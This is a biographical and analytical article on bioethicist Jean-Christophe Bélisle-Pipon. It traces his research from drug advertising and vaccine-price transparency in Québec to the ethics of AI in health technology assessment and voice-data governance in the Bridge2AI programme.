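# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon: from pharmaceutical policy to the ethics of health AI

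## Physics, Pfizer and pharmaceutical ethics in Québec (to 2018)

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon is a Canadian bioethicist who studies moral questions in medicine, health research and health policy. He is an assistant professor in health ethics at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in British Columbia, where he directs a research group called the alethics lab. Most of his current work concerns artificial intelligence in health care. He first trained in physics and worked for a drug company, then studied in graduate school how drug companies address the public and how governments buy from them. Years later, he returned to one concept from that period, therapeutic misconception, in his work on chatbots.

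### Training and industry years

According to his SFU profile page, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon took all three of his degrees at the Université de Montréal: a BSc in physics with a minor in ethics and law (2010), an MA in bioethics (2013) and a PhD in biomedical sciences, bioethics option (2017). After the physics degree, he worked at Pfizer for six years in clinical research, regulatory affairs and business intelligence. The job must have overlapped with his graduate studies, since he finished his doctorate only seven years after his BSc. As a research assistant to Québec's Commissioner of Health and Welfare, he also documented how the province regulates drugs and helped to frame recommendations for its health ministry.

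His master's thesis, *De la binarité au modèle AI3R*, proposed an "ecosystemic" bioethics for judging the conduct of the biopharmaceutical industry. As a doctoral student he narrowed his focus to drug marketing and the responsibilities of the companies that do it and the regulators who permit it. His main co-author was Bryn Williams-Jones, a bioethicist at the university's School of Public Health.

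### Advertising, information and the 40over40 campaign

Canada, like nearly every developed country except the United States and New Zealand, restricts the advertising of prescription drugs to the public. A company may advertise a drug's name, price and quantity, but not what it treats or how well it works. The worry is that patients who misjudge a drug's benefits and risks will press their doctors for it, and that insurers will pay for the resulting prescriptions.

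In the late 1990s the federal health department, Health Canada, relaxed its restrictions and allowed companies to run two kinds of ad. A reminder ad names a drug but not the disease. A help-seeking ad describes the disease and urges viewers to see a doctor, without naming a drug or company. Advertising Standards Canada, one of two independent bodies that oversee drug promotion for Health Canada, classes help-seeking ads as direct-to-consumer information (DTCI), along with brochures, websites and social media about a disease. Companies submit this material voluntarily, and the body's recommendations are not binding.

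Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones (2015), in *Drug Familiarization and Therapeutic Misconception Via Direct-to-Consumer Information*, argued that advertising and information are not distinct in practice. They examined "40over40", a Canadian campaign on erectile dysfunction that Eli Lilly, the maker of Cialis, launched in 2010. A television spot described the condition and sent viewers to a website with a self-test and a list of treatments. The name refers to the claim that 40 percent of men over 40 have some degree of the condition. The website gave no scientific reference for this figure. Advertising Standards Canada reviewed the campaign and found it compliant. Bélisle-Pipon's six years at Pfizer are relevant to reading the case because Pfizer makes Viagra, the main rival of Cialis, although the argument rests on a public website and public rules.

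Drug familiarization is their term for what such a campaign does: it accustoms people to a disease and to a drug as its solution. By running help-seeking ads and reminder ads together, they argue, a company can do six things:

1. build awareness of the disease as an important public health problem;
2. convince a wide audience that they may have it and should consult a doctor;
3. suggest that the solution is medical, which in practice means a drug;
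4. make drugs look better than other treatments;
5. steer people to one drug, so that they ask for it by name;
6. keep the company's own interest out of sight.

They connect this to evaluative conditioning, in which repeated pairing changes how people feel about a product without giving them any reason to.

Most of their evidence comes from the layout of the website. Cialis was listed first among the treatments, as Option A, in a space twice as wide as any other. Pumps, injections and implants came much further down, with unappealing descriptions, and counselling and psychotherapy did not appear. In the table of pills, a change of shading made the rare side effects and contraindications look separate from the rest. To find out who had paid for the site, a visitor had to open the privacy statement or the terms and conditions, listed in the smallest type on the page.

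The hidden sponsorship is the most awkward finding for the regulator, because Lilly was following the guidelines, which recommend that companies keep disease information separate from the name of the drug or its maker. A rule against covert selling therefore produces unsigned messages. On this website, the message appeared beside the logos of Advertising Standards Canada and the Canadian Urological Association, and viewers could easily mistake it for a government health campaign.

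Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones also assessed the campaign using Health Canada's guidance for distinguishing advertising from other activities. They judged two of the seven considerations, context and audience, to be neutral. The other five pointed wholly or mostly towards promotion: who delivers the message, who sponsors it, who controls the content, what it contains and how often it runs. No single factor is decisive under the guidance, and they assume that the campaign passed because it described several drugs and not only Lilly's. The assessment is less damning than it looks, because only the finding on content is specific to 40over40. The other four follow almost automatically from the fact that a company paid for the campaign and wrote it, so a scrupulous company-funded campaign would fail on them too.

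The self-test has five questions, each worth up to 5 points, and a score of 21 or lower out of 25 comes with the advice to consider speaking to a doctor. The first question is about a man's confidence that he can get and keep an erection. The other four concern sexual activity, and each includes an answer worth zero for men who have had none. A man with very high confidence and no sexual activity therefore scores 5, although nothing in his answers indicates a disorder. A sexually active man who gives the second-best answer to every question scores 20, which is also low enough to prompt the advice.

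In *Regulating Direct-to-Consumer Drug Information*, a shorter companion paper for a policy journal, Bélisle Pipon and Williams-Jones (2015) concluded that the quiz was meant to send men to the doctor whatever their score. This conclusion is somewhat too strong. The quiz is a shortened form of the International Index of Erectile Function, a questionnaire designed for clinical trials, so it had a scientific basis even if the website did not explain it. Lilly also told visitors that only a doctor could confirm the condition, and it addressed the advice to men who scored 21 or lower. But every visitor saw the same text, which ended with an instruction to make an appointment. Scoring abstinence as zero is also hard to defend in a test that men take alone, without a clinician to ask why they were abstinent.

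The policy paper adds that Cialis had little competition for public attention by the time of the campaign. Viagra was older, and Pfizer had lost its Canadian patent in 2012, two years early, after the Supreme Court found that the application had not properly disclosed the active compound. The makers of the other competing drugs had largely stopped advertising. A campaign that named no drug could therefore still benefit Cialis, because it was the only one viewers had in mind. Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones want regulators to take this into account. Their description of how the advertising works seems right, but their proposal would be odd as law, because the same advertisement could be acceptable one year and unacceptable the next if a competitor stopped advertising.

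### Therapeutic misconception outside the clinic

The second half of the longer paper takes the concept of therapeutic misconception from research ethics. In a clinical trial, this is a participant's failure to understand that the study exists to produce general knowledge. Patients know that their doctor has a duty to act in their interest. They assume that this duty carries over to the trial and that they were enrolled because it will help them, which undermines their consent.

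Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones argue that something similar happens when consumers see DTCI campaigns as "well-intentioned mechanisms for raising public awareness" that pass on scientifically valid information about treatment. People are used to government campaigns on smoking or exercise, which aim to serve the public interest, and they extend that trust to campaigns whose sponsors may have different interests. They add that viewers take part in the deception. Viewers who see the television spot and then look up the website feel that they are searching freely, so they are less likely to ask what is missing from the results, such as the risks or the sponsor's identity. Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones therefore think that telling people to be more media-savvy is not enough, and that clinicians, researchers, industry and government have to change the setting in which people make this mistake.

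The analogy holds in that both people mistake the purpose of an activity and rely on it more than they should. It is weaker in another respect, because a trial participant has already put his body at the researchers' disposal, while a man who has misread a website still has to persuade a doctor to write a prescription, and the doctor can correct him. How much harm the misconception does depends on how often doctors give in, an empirical question that the paper leaves to other literature.

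They propose treating DTCI as "direct-to-consumer indirect advertising" and restricting it much as Canada restricts drug advertising. Review would no longer be voluntary. They also ask for clearer disclosure of the interests behind a campaign, checks on the scientific rigour of its claims, and more information from health agencies and universities. Some of these demands conflict. If Lilly's name had been at the top of the 40over40 site, fewer visitors would have mistaken it for a public service, but the site would also have linked the disease to the maker of a drug for it, which the advertising rules exist to prevent. The papers do not settle which harm is worse, or whether any help-seeking ad would be allowed under the stricter rules.

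Supporters of drug advertising say it tells patients what treatments exist and encourages them to seek help. Bélisle-Pipon and Williams-Jones grant that DTCI can help people understand their symptoms and assess their needs. The argument has some force when men are embarrassed to mention a condition. A company with a treatment to sell has a reason to pay for airtime, while a health ministry may not. A man who sees a doctor because of an advertisement may also leave with advice on stress or diet rather than a prescription.

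The two papers cannot show whether the good outweighs the harm in this instance. They rely on a reading of one campaign, without a survey of who viewers thought was behind the website or a count of visits to doctors, requests for Cialis or prescriptions that a doctor should have refused. The policy paper cites a US analysis by Schwartz and Woloshin of an unbranded "low testosterone" campaign, which found comparable tactics, including a lowered bar for diagnosis. These tactics are therefore probably not unique to Lilly, but their effect on patients is still inferred from marketing theory and research on ordinary drug advertising.

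*Dear DTCA, Please Don't Deceive Me, Don't Play on My Fantasy* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2016) presents the main objections to drug advertising to a different audience, as a song from the point of view of a patient targeted by the ads.

### The price of Bexsero

The other dispute of his doctoral years was about a government purchase. Meningococcus is a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood infections. These infections are rare but progress quickly and often leave lasting damage. From 2003, a virulent serogroup B strain spread through Québec. The Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean region was the worst affected, with 74 cases between 2006 and 2013. In *Impact épidémiologique de la campagne de vaccination contre le méningocoque*, De Wals and Deceuninck (2015) give the rate there as 3.4 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 0.7 across the province.

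In December 2013 Health Canada approved Bexsero, a new vaccine against serogroup B meningococcal disease, then owned by Novartis and later by GSK. In February 2014, after another Québec adolescent had died of the disease, Novartis (2014) announced that health practitioners could obtain the vaccine. The ministry asked the immunization committee of the province's public health institute whether to use it in the regions with the most disease.

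The committee said yes, with reservations, in *Avis sur la pertinence d’une intervention visant à contrôler une incidence élevée* (De Wals, Deceuninck and colleagues, 2014). There was evidence that the vaccine raised protective antibodies, but no clinical trial had measured whether it prevented disease. When a dose cost more than $30, most of the economic simulations gave an unfavourable result, above $40,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life weighted for its quality). Vaccination was most cost-effective in Saguenay–Lac-Saint-Jean, where the disease was most common and 9 percent of the patients under 21 had died over the previous eight years. The committee unanimously recommended vaccinating the region's residents aged 20 and under.

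The campaign began in early May 2014, and about 83 percent of some 56,000 eligible people received a first dose. The ministry then declined to disclose what it had paid for the vaccine, calling the price an industrial secret. Bélisle-Pipon objected in *Protecting public health or commercial interests*, a 2017 paper with Ringuette, Doudenkova and Williams-Jones. They argued that cost-effectiveness is crucial to judging the choice of a vaccine, and that outsiders cannot work it out without the price. They also argued that the government had a legal duty to disclose major expenses, and that citizens cannot hold it to account for a decision without knowing its cost.

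By then he had already taken legal action to learn the price of a vaccine dose. Gauthier (2018), in *Pricing Transparency in Quebec*, a note from a consultancy that follows drug pricing, dates Bélisle-Pipon's request for the price to 2015. The health ministry and GSK opposed him before Québec's access to information commission, which ruled in his favour in 2018, when he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Profession Santé's *Un jeune bioéthicien force GSK à dévoiler le prix d’un vaccin* ("A young bioethicist forces GSK to disclose the price of a vaccine") reported the news to Québec's health professionals.

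Québec's access law protects secrets that third parties, here GSK, provide to public bodies. In the reasoning Gauthier quotes, the commission held that a price a public body agrees to pay is a term of a contract to which the state is a party, not information provided by a third party. On that reading, the exemption does not apply, whatever the two sides have agreed in a non-disclosure agreement. The commission added that companies dealing with public bodies must expect a degree of transparency, as "the concession to be made to be able to contract with the State".

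The ministry paid $10.2 million for 130,000 doses, according to De Wals (2019) in *Epidemiology and Control of Meningococcal Disease in Canada*. That is about $78 a dose, or 2.6 times the $30 threshold above which the institute's simulations were mostly unfavourable. Profession Santé reported at the time that Québec had paid four times the price that the institute judged acceptable, which would imply a threshold of about $20 rather than $30. Either way, the ministry paid well above what its advisers considered good value. But the advisers had recommended the campaign knowing that the economics might be poor, so the price does not show that the ministry ignored them.

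SFU describes the decision as a precedent on the transparency of vaccine procurement agreements. The commission's reading of the access law covers a vaccine that the state buys outright, and it does not obviously extend to the rebates that the minister may negotiate with manufacturers for medicines on Québec's public drug list. According to a court judgment published by the law firm Fasken, the amounts of those rebates are confidential and never appear on the list.

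Companies have a serious argument for secrecy. A manufacturer that sells the same product to many countries may give one of them a low price only if the others do not find out, since they would all demand the same. A buyer who insists on publishing the price may then lose the discount. Gauthier raised this worry about the Québec ruling, asking whether such deals would now be "off the table" and warning of a serious risk to the Canadian market. A critic whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca rejected this argument, pointing to the World Health Assembly's 2019 call for price transparency. Under secrecy, a buyer who cannot see what others pay has only the seller's word that it got a discount. The Bexsero purchase does not show whether secrecy lowers prices. RAMQ (2020), Québec's health insurance board, listed the vaccine at $1,035.30 for ten doses, about a third more per dose than the ministry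 had paid. The difference could reflect a bulk discount or six years of price increases.

None of this is evidence against the vaccine itself, whose early results were encouraging but hard to interpret. De Wals and Deceuninck found no cases in the region from the start of the campaign to the end of 2014. The average rate from 2006 to 2013 implied 3.5 cases in the second half of 2014, with about a 3 percent chance of seeing none. The much lower 2012 rate implied one case, with a 37 percent chance of seeing none. The disease had been declining before vaccination began, so the comparison depends on the choice of baseline year.

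Four years of data strengthened the case. In *Impact of a mass vaccination campaign against Serogroup B meningococcal disease* (2019), Deceuninck and colleagues reported that yearly incidence in the target group fell from 11.4 per 100,000 before the campaign to 0.4 after it. After accounting for the decline in the rest of the province, they estimated that the campaign had cut the risk of disease in the region by 86 percent (confidence interval −2 to 98 percent). They estimated the direct protection of vaccinated people at 79 percent, but with a much wider interval (−231 to 99 percent) because the estimate was based on only a handful of cases. The US immunization advisory committee cautioned in *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020) that such a wide interval limits the conclusions that can be drawn. The vaccine probably worked, but how well it worked is uncertain.

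The vaccine may also have protected against gonorrhoea, which is caused by a related bacterium. Gonorrhoea became less common among vaccinated people aged 14 to 20 in the region, while it increased among older, unvaccinated residents. *Looking beyond meningococcal B with the 4CMenB vaccine* reports an estimated 59 percent reduction in risk, which was also not statistically significant.

Because the price was public, anyone could in principle have worked out whether the campaign was worth the money, but De Wals notes that nobody had done so by 2019. By a crude calculation, the fall in incidence in a target group of about 59,500 people amounts to some 26 fewer cases over four years. If the vaccine caused the whole fall, Québec spent roughly $390,000 on doses for each case avoided. A proper evaluation would have to add the cost of giving the injections, exclude cases that would have been avoided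 without the vaccine, and count the deaths and disabilities prevented, including any after the fourth year.

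## Harvard, McGill and the first work on AI (2017 to 2023)

After his doctorate, Bélisle-Pipon spent 2017 to 2020 at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, biotechnology and bioethics. The Center's *Jean-Christophe Belisle Pipon* page lists him as a visiting researcher, while SFU lists those years as a postdoctoral fellowship. The two descriptions are compatible because the Center hosted him while he held a postdoctoral fellowship from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the federal funding agency. The Center's December 2017 notice, *Introducing Blogger Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon*, also mentions a fellowship at Dalhousie University's Health Law Institute and his appointment as managing editor of the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* from 2 January 2018. He had co-founded the open-access journal *BioéthiqueOnline* in 2012.

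In 2020 he took a second fellowship, at McGill University's Institute for Health and Social Policy and Faculty of Law, and in 2021 he joined SFU.

His Harvard profile describes work on drug marketing and on patients' involvement in research, but does not mention AI. He was still publishing on drug policy. In a 2018 paper listed on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, he and his co-authors examined the conflicts of interest of Québec's immunization advisers, using a scale they devised to rate experts' dependence on commercial interests.

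### Patients as partners in research

Health research funders increasingly want patients to help plan and run studies as well as take part as subjects. In *Early-career researchers’ views on ethical dimensions of patient engagement in research*, Bélisle-Pipon, Rouleau and Birko (2018) asked new researchers what ethical problems they expected from this. They used a Delphi survey, in which panellists answer several rounds of questions anonymously and each round builds on the answers to the last. They invited all 25 recipients of awards from a Québec unit that supports patient-oriented research. Eighteen completed the first two rounds in 2016, and 16 completed the third. Twelve of the 16 were mainly students.

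The panel worried most about "professional patients", a small group whom researchers recruit so often that they come to think more like researchers than like other patients. Pay came second, and two concerns tied for third: whether researchers would properly recognize what patients know, and whether they would promise patient engagement to win a grant and then drop it. The panellists leaned slightly towards agreeing that they might change a protocol to qualify for funding reserved for projects that engage patients (a mean of 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 7). Although the authors see a tension here, a researcher who changes a protocol to include patients, and then includes them, has done what the funder wanted.

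Panellists were also unsure whether they could prepare an application to a research ethics board on their own (3.94, just under the midpoint). Less experienced panellists worried more about professional patients, and more experienced ones worried more about pay. The panel had 16 people, all from one province, so these results can suggest topics for further study but cannot show what young researchers in general think.

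Bélisle-Pipon soon had his own difficulty with an ethics board when he proposed a study that gave citizens and patients equal standing with academic and policy experts. The board objected on grounds of fairness in compensation. In *Equality and Equity in Compensating Patient Engagement in Research* (2021), he, Vincent Couture and Marie-Christine Roy argued that boards should be able to make an exception for patients and citizens instead of requiring equal compensation for all types of participants. An exception is easy to justify when an expert takes part during paid working hours and a patient gives up free time.

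Patients' complaints support part of this. In *Patient partner perspectives on compensation*, a survey report on Canadian patient partners, one respondent described attending more than 60 meetings for free and later learning that the doctors had received generous stipends. Equal pay would have been enough to correct that injustice. An exception matters when a board's idea of equality would leave everyone unpaid, or spend a small budget on people already salaried for the work. The exception also has a drawback that the 2018 panel had foreseen, since regular payment may help to create professional patients.

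### The turn to AI

His work on AI appears to date from 2020. On 20 June, he and his colleagues ran the first literature search for a review of AI and big data in population health, and in December they ran another for a paper on AI in health technology assessment. Couture, who works in the nursing faculty at Université Laval, and Roy, then at the Université de Montréal, co-wrote both with him. Couture had already worked with him on a project that brought artists and bioethicists together.

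His SFU profile states only one explicit link to drug policy, his return to therapeutic misconception in his later work on chatbots. The other links are inferences. The agencies that assess AI for health systems also assess drugs, so someone who knew drug regulation had a natural way into the field. He had also been asking for some time when a case deserves special rules. In 2018 he, Louise Ringuette and two other colleagues criticized an exemption in Québec's access law that lets most public institutions doing public health research keep their uses of personal data secret. He argued for an exception in the compensation paper, and in his first major paper on AI he asked whether AI should be treated as an exception too.

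### Is AI exceptional?

A new drug or device usually faces two kinds of review. A regulator such as Health Canada or the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell it. Other bodies then carry out health technology assessment (HTA), which informs a health system's decision to adopt or pay for it. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) reviewed the scholarly literature on the strain that AI puts on HTA. Bélisle-Pipon wrote it with Couture, Roy, I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, and Isabelle Ganache and Mireille Goetghebeur of INESSS, Québec's assessment institute.

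They searched five databases for articles published from 2016 to 2020, kept 29 of the 366 results and found 17 more by snowballing. Twenty-eight of these articles discussed what sets AI apart. They grouped the claims under five headings: the technology's features, its effects on whole health systems, people's expectations of it, the ethical problems it raises and its demands on assessors.

The most convincing of these claims is about software that keeps learning. A drug has a fixed formulation and dose, and changing them often requires a new approval. An "unlocked" algorithm can change as it processes new data, without its users knowing, so assessors may approve a system that soon behaves differently. But most of the AI products that the FDA had approved by then were "locked", meaning that the same input always produces the same output, which makes them much closer to ordinary devices. A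 locked product can still go out of date as medical knowledge and patient populations change, and poorer hospitals may be unable to pay for updates. Older treatments also go out of date, so AI differs from them only in degree on this point.

AI can also carry habits from one health system into another. Suppose doctors in one place often bill for a more expensive procedure than the one they performed. An algorithm trained on their billing records will recommend the expensive procedure elsewhere as normal practice. Unlike a drug, a treatment guideline can also carry such habits, but doctors can read it and dispute its recommendations.

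Other supposed differences look smaller on inspection. Many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it did. Assessors could judge a locked algorithm in the same way if developers tested it on patients like those it would serve. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues report that most developers had not done so, and that AI often reaches clinics within months of its development. This gap in the evidence is serious, but developers could close it. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues also cite an argument that an outdated algorithm is harder to withdraw than a drug because it is embedded in a hospital's computer systems. That depends on the product, since a company that runs the software on its own servers can switch it off everywhere at once.

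The heading on expectations is mostly about people. It includes automation bias, the tendency to think a result is better because a machine produced it. A doctor who disagrees with the machine can then need more data than the machine used. The authors point out that genetics attracted similar excitement around 2000 and nanotechnology in the 2010s, and that AI's exceptional status may fade in the same way.

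None of the articles in the sample clearly argued that AI is unexceptional. The authors offer some reasons for discounting this agreement, including hype and the weak incentive to publish a finding that nothing is new. Their search method is another reason, because in four of the five databases an article had to match a term such as "ethics", "law", "policy" or "trust" to appear in the results. An article by an assessor who had evaluated an AI tool by the usual methods without trouble would have been less likely to appear. Cohen had also co-written one of the articles on locked and unlocked algorithms that the review cites repeatedly.

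Some articles in the sample dissented. One described AI's problems as a mixture of "new challenges and new versions of old challenges", and another noted that some AI products share features with standard technologies. *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* (2021), a research ethics paper, raises a more basic objection: AI is a collection of technologies with very different effects, so treating its impacts as uniform is unhelpful. On this view, "Is AI exceptional?" is too broad a question, because a locked program that reads eye scans needs different scrutiny from an adaptive system that decides which patients a hospital sees first.

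Scholars have since tried to adapt HTA to AI. Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024), for example, proposed a way to do so in *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*. Bélisle-Pipon and his co-authors would probably not object. They want assessors to follow a product over its whole "lifecycle", revising their judgment as evidence from real use comes in, and they conclude that it may be too early to say whether AI is exceptional. The two groups therefore disagree less than the word "exceptional" suggests, and mostly about practical matters. Repeated assessment takes a lot of money and staff, and the review found that HTA agencies were not yet equipped for it.

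### The "black box" in AI ethics

By the early 2020s, governments, companies and civil society groups had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI. In *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem*, Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues (2023) examined how the advice in 47 major documents was developed. Only 38 percent of the documents reported any engagement with stakeholders, 9 percent reported involving citizens, and 15 percent explained the method behind their ethical conclusions. Private companies were the least likely to consult anyone.

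Critics already complained that such guidelines were too vague to apply. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture, Roy and Erica Monteferrante added that readers cannot tell who wrote them or how, although most are presented as putting people and the common good first. They borrowed the term "black box" from complaints about opaque algorithms. The comparison is imperfect, because the engineers who build such an algorithm may be unable to explain its output, whereas a committee knows whom it consulted and could publish the list.

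They also found that documents with stakeholder engagement gave fuller and more usable guidance. This does not show that consultation improved the documents, because an organization with more time and money may both consult more people and write a better document. The researchers also rated completeness on scales they had designed themselves. They could count only engagement disclosed in the documents or related public material, so some documents that reported none may have involved outsiders. They also counted documents drafted entirely by internal committees as having no engagement, even when the organization had many members. These limitations weaken the finding about quality more than the finding about disclosure.

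The reference list shows a connection to his earlier work, since it includes his doctoral thesis on drug companies' communications with patients and a study of the drug industry's self-regulation of its advertising. The resemblance to the unsigned erectile dysfunction website is a fairly safe inference, because in both cases he wanted to know who was behind a message that claimed to serve the public.

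### AI before research ethics boards

Research ethics boards review studies on people before they begin, and can refuse approval. In *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* (2023), Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon asked whether boards are equipped to review AI research. Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 657 articles from 2016 to 2021, read 68 in full and kept 28. Obvia, a Québec-based observatory on the social effects of AI, lists the lead author, Sarah Bouhouita-Guermech, as a doctoral student in bioethics at the Université de Montréal.

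They concluded that boards lack the knowledge and the tools. A board has to judge whether a study's risks are reasonable, but it has no effective way to check whether an AI system's results are valid. It also has to make sure that participants understand what they are agreeing to, but researchers may be unable to explain how the system reaches its predictions. Telling participants that an algorithm has classified them as at risk of an illness, without being able to say why, may only confuse them. Stricter consent rules can also bias the data. If researchers need permission for every record in a large dataset, the people who agree may differ from those who do not.

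Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues call for standard guidelines, which would help research ethics boards with the projects they review. But their review also describes projects that never reach a board. In the United Kingdom, for example, some research using social media posts, location data or anonymous health records needs no ethics approval. Boards also concentrate on a study's participants and give less attention to people whom the finished system may affect later. Better guidance would solve neither problem unless boards also had a wider remit. The review comes close to proposing this when it suggests that boards consider the broader social effects of AI research.

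The conclusion that boards are ill-equipped is based on what other authors wrote about them. The study did not survey board members or compare their decisions on AI projects with their decisions on other research. The articles date from 2021 or earlier, so the review also cannot show how boards have responded to the language models that researchers now use routinely.

### Population health: the 2025 review

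The search that began in June 2020 did not lead to a publication until September 2025. In *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, Couture, Roy and colleagues (2025) screened 5,173 records and analysed 243 articles, a far larger sample than in the earlier reviews. The review is the most recent publication in this line of work, but it covers the debate before the release of ChatGPT, because they last updated their search in November 2021, a year before that release.

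They found that the literature on health benefits was mostly speculative and ambivalent. Many authors expected AI to make care cheaper and easier to reach, and many feared that the gains would go to people already well off. A system developed with data from rich countries may recommend treatment that a poorer country cannot provide. People without access to digital technology may be missing from the data, while those who have access but little understanding of it may be overrepresented because they are more likely to consent without realizing it. People who never took part in a study can also face discrimination if they share identifying characteristics with those who did.

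Couture and colleagues treat control over data as a determinant of health, alongside people's behaviour and the health care system. They reason that whoever controls the data can decide who benefits from it, and so can affect the health of whole populations. Some of the authors they reviewed favoured giving individuals more control, while others preferred collective ownership by communities or nations. Either approach could conflict with another view in the literature, that people have a duty to share their health data because everyone benefits from the research. By the time the review appeared, Bélisle-Pipon had spent three years on a practical version of this problem in Bridge2AI, a US programme that builds health datasets for AI.

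## The ethics of voice data in Bridge2AI (2022 to 2026)

In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding Bridge2AI, a four-year programme to speed up the use of AI in biomedical and behavioural research. Its teams collect health data in forms that other researchers can use to train AI models. The output of the four main projects totals more than 30 terabytes, according to a conference panel outline from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA).

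Bélisle-Pipon worked on two of Bridge2AI's projects. Voice as a Biomarker of Health, led by Yael Bensoussan of the University of South Florida and Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, records patients whose illnesses may change how they sound. Cell Maps for AI, led by Trey Ideker of the University of California San Diego, maps human cells. Mah (2022) reported in *FHS assistant professor to co-develop ethics standards for innovative new AI initiative* that he would co-lead the ethics module for both projects with Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist then at the Université de Montréal. Ravitsky later became president of The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York state. According to SFU, Bélisle-Pipon also co-led the ethics working group for the whole programme and chairs the voice project's data access committee.

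The university also calls him the only principal investigator in the US$130 million programme based outside the United States, which fits the years after Ravitsky's move better than 2022, when both worked in Canada. It says, too, that his lab wrote the rules for collecting and sharing the voice data. The project's general documentation (Sigaras, Zisimopoulos and colleagues, 2025, in *Bridge2AI Voice Docs*) lists 17 contributors, two of them at SFU. The project as a whole was clearly a joint effort, but the list doesn't show who drafted the access rules.

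### How a voice becomes health data

Speaking depends on the lungs, larynx, mouth and brain, so a disease in any of them can change how a person sounds. Parkinson's disease can make speech slow and monotonous, and researchers have linked depression to a lower pitch. A vocal biomarker is a measurable feature of the voice that helps detect or monitor a disease.

*Bridge2AI-Voice* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turns recordings into data. Patients at specialty clinics hold a vowel, read set texts and do other speaking tasks, usually wearing a headset connected to a tablet. They also answer questionnaires about their health and anything else that might affect their voice. Software then computes measurements from each recording, including pitch, loudness, the estimated position of the tongue and lips, and a spectrogram, which charts the strength of each frequency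 over time. Researchers can combine these measurements with the patients' diagnoses to train a model to detect signs of disease in new voices.

Bélisle-Pipon and Ravitsky co-wrote *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 articles. It reports that voices are harder to anonymize than faces or irises. Speech varies each time a person talks, so techniques that rely on a fixed template do not work for voices. A recording may also allow someone to infer the speaker's age, body measurements, native language, socioeconomic status or level of intoxication, though Malo and colleagues did not test how accurate such inferences are. More than half of the articles were themselves reviews, so the evidence is thinner than their number suggests.

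They conclude that voice data need a "contextualist, not exceptionalist" approach. This is a firmer answer than Bélisle-Pipon gave in 2021, when he and his co-authors thought it might be too early to say whether AI was exceptional. The approach also suits voice data because a listener learns much less from a cough than from a conversation, so a single rule would be too strict for coughs or too lax for conversations.

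### From consent to release

Before a clinic visit, project staff screen patients and ask eligible ones to consent to being recorded and to having their data shared. The University of South Florida's research ethics board approved this process for the adult dataset. A separate children's dataset comes from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, whose own board approved it. For that dataset, either a parent or the participant consents.

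The team then removes the identifiers listed in US health privacy law, such as names and exact dates. It puts everyone aged 90 or above in one group and reduces location to country and state or province. To make speakers harder to identify, it withholds speaker embeddings (numerical summaries of what makes a voice distinctive) and drops every second time step from the spectrograms. Some risk of identification remains because researchers need much of the same detail to look for disease.

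Adults who speak freely in a recording may mention a name or a workplace, so the project currently releases pitch, loudness and similar measurements from those recordings and withholds spectrograms and transcripts until further review. The children's release does include spectrograms of free speech, because staff listened to every such recording first.

Anyone can use the project's processing code. To get the measurements derived from participants' data, researchers must become credentialed users of PhysioNet, an online repository for biomedical research, and sign an agreement. The original audio is harder to obtain, because applicants must go through the access committee and have their institution sign off, according to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026). Some answers, including details of medication and substance use, are also available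 only through controlled access. So the committee's most important decisions seem to concern the audio and these sensitive answers.

PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, published with an earlier version of the adult dataset, sets these terms for the derived data:

- Users may do commercial or non-commercial research, but may not try to identify or contact participants.
- They may not use the data in ways likely to harm or stigmatize participants, their families, their communities or specific populations.
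- They may share the data with outside collaborators only if the collaborators have their own authorization.
- They must report a breach immediately, and destroy the data when they no longer need them or when the provider asks.

A company can also patent discoveries that build on the data, as long as it does not use its rights to keep others from the data or from conclusions drawn from them. PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) sets a stricter condition for the children's data, limiting the published dataset to non-commercial research.

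These rules depend heavily on users keeping their promises and reporting their own failures, and someone who obtains a leaked copy has made no such promises. Withdrawal is another weak point. The current adult release omits 19 people who were in the previous one, because their eligibility, consent or sharing status had changed or because none of their recordings passed a new quality check. Researchers who downloaded the earlier version may still have those people's data. The provider can ask them to destroy it, but the agreement does not mention models they have already trained on it.

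The adult dataset, now in version 4.0.0, covers 1,370 people from five US and Canadian sites, whose 48,226 recordings last about 190 hours in total. Of these people, 263 enrolled as controls and only 23 completed the tasks in Spanish. *Bridge2AI-Voice Pediatric Dataset* (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, 2026) adds 41,831 recordings from 656 children aged 2 to 17. Together the two datasets cover 2,026 people, up from 306 in the first PhysioNet release in February 2025. The project set out to collect 10,000 voices, according to the University of South Florida's *Landmark AI project led by USF Health harnesses voice to diagnose disease*, so it has reached only about a fifth of its target.

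It is too early to judge how useful the data are. PhysioNet's *Metrics* counted 773 registered viewers of the adult dataset between December 2025 and June 2026. That figure adds the counts for five versions, so it may include the same people more than once. PhysioNet also lists 24 publications that cite the dataset, including studies of airway narrowing and Parkinson's disease, but a publication can cite the dataset without using it.

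### What stakeholders want and what start-ups disclose

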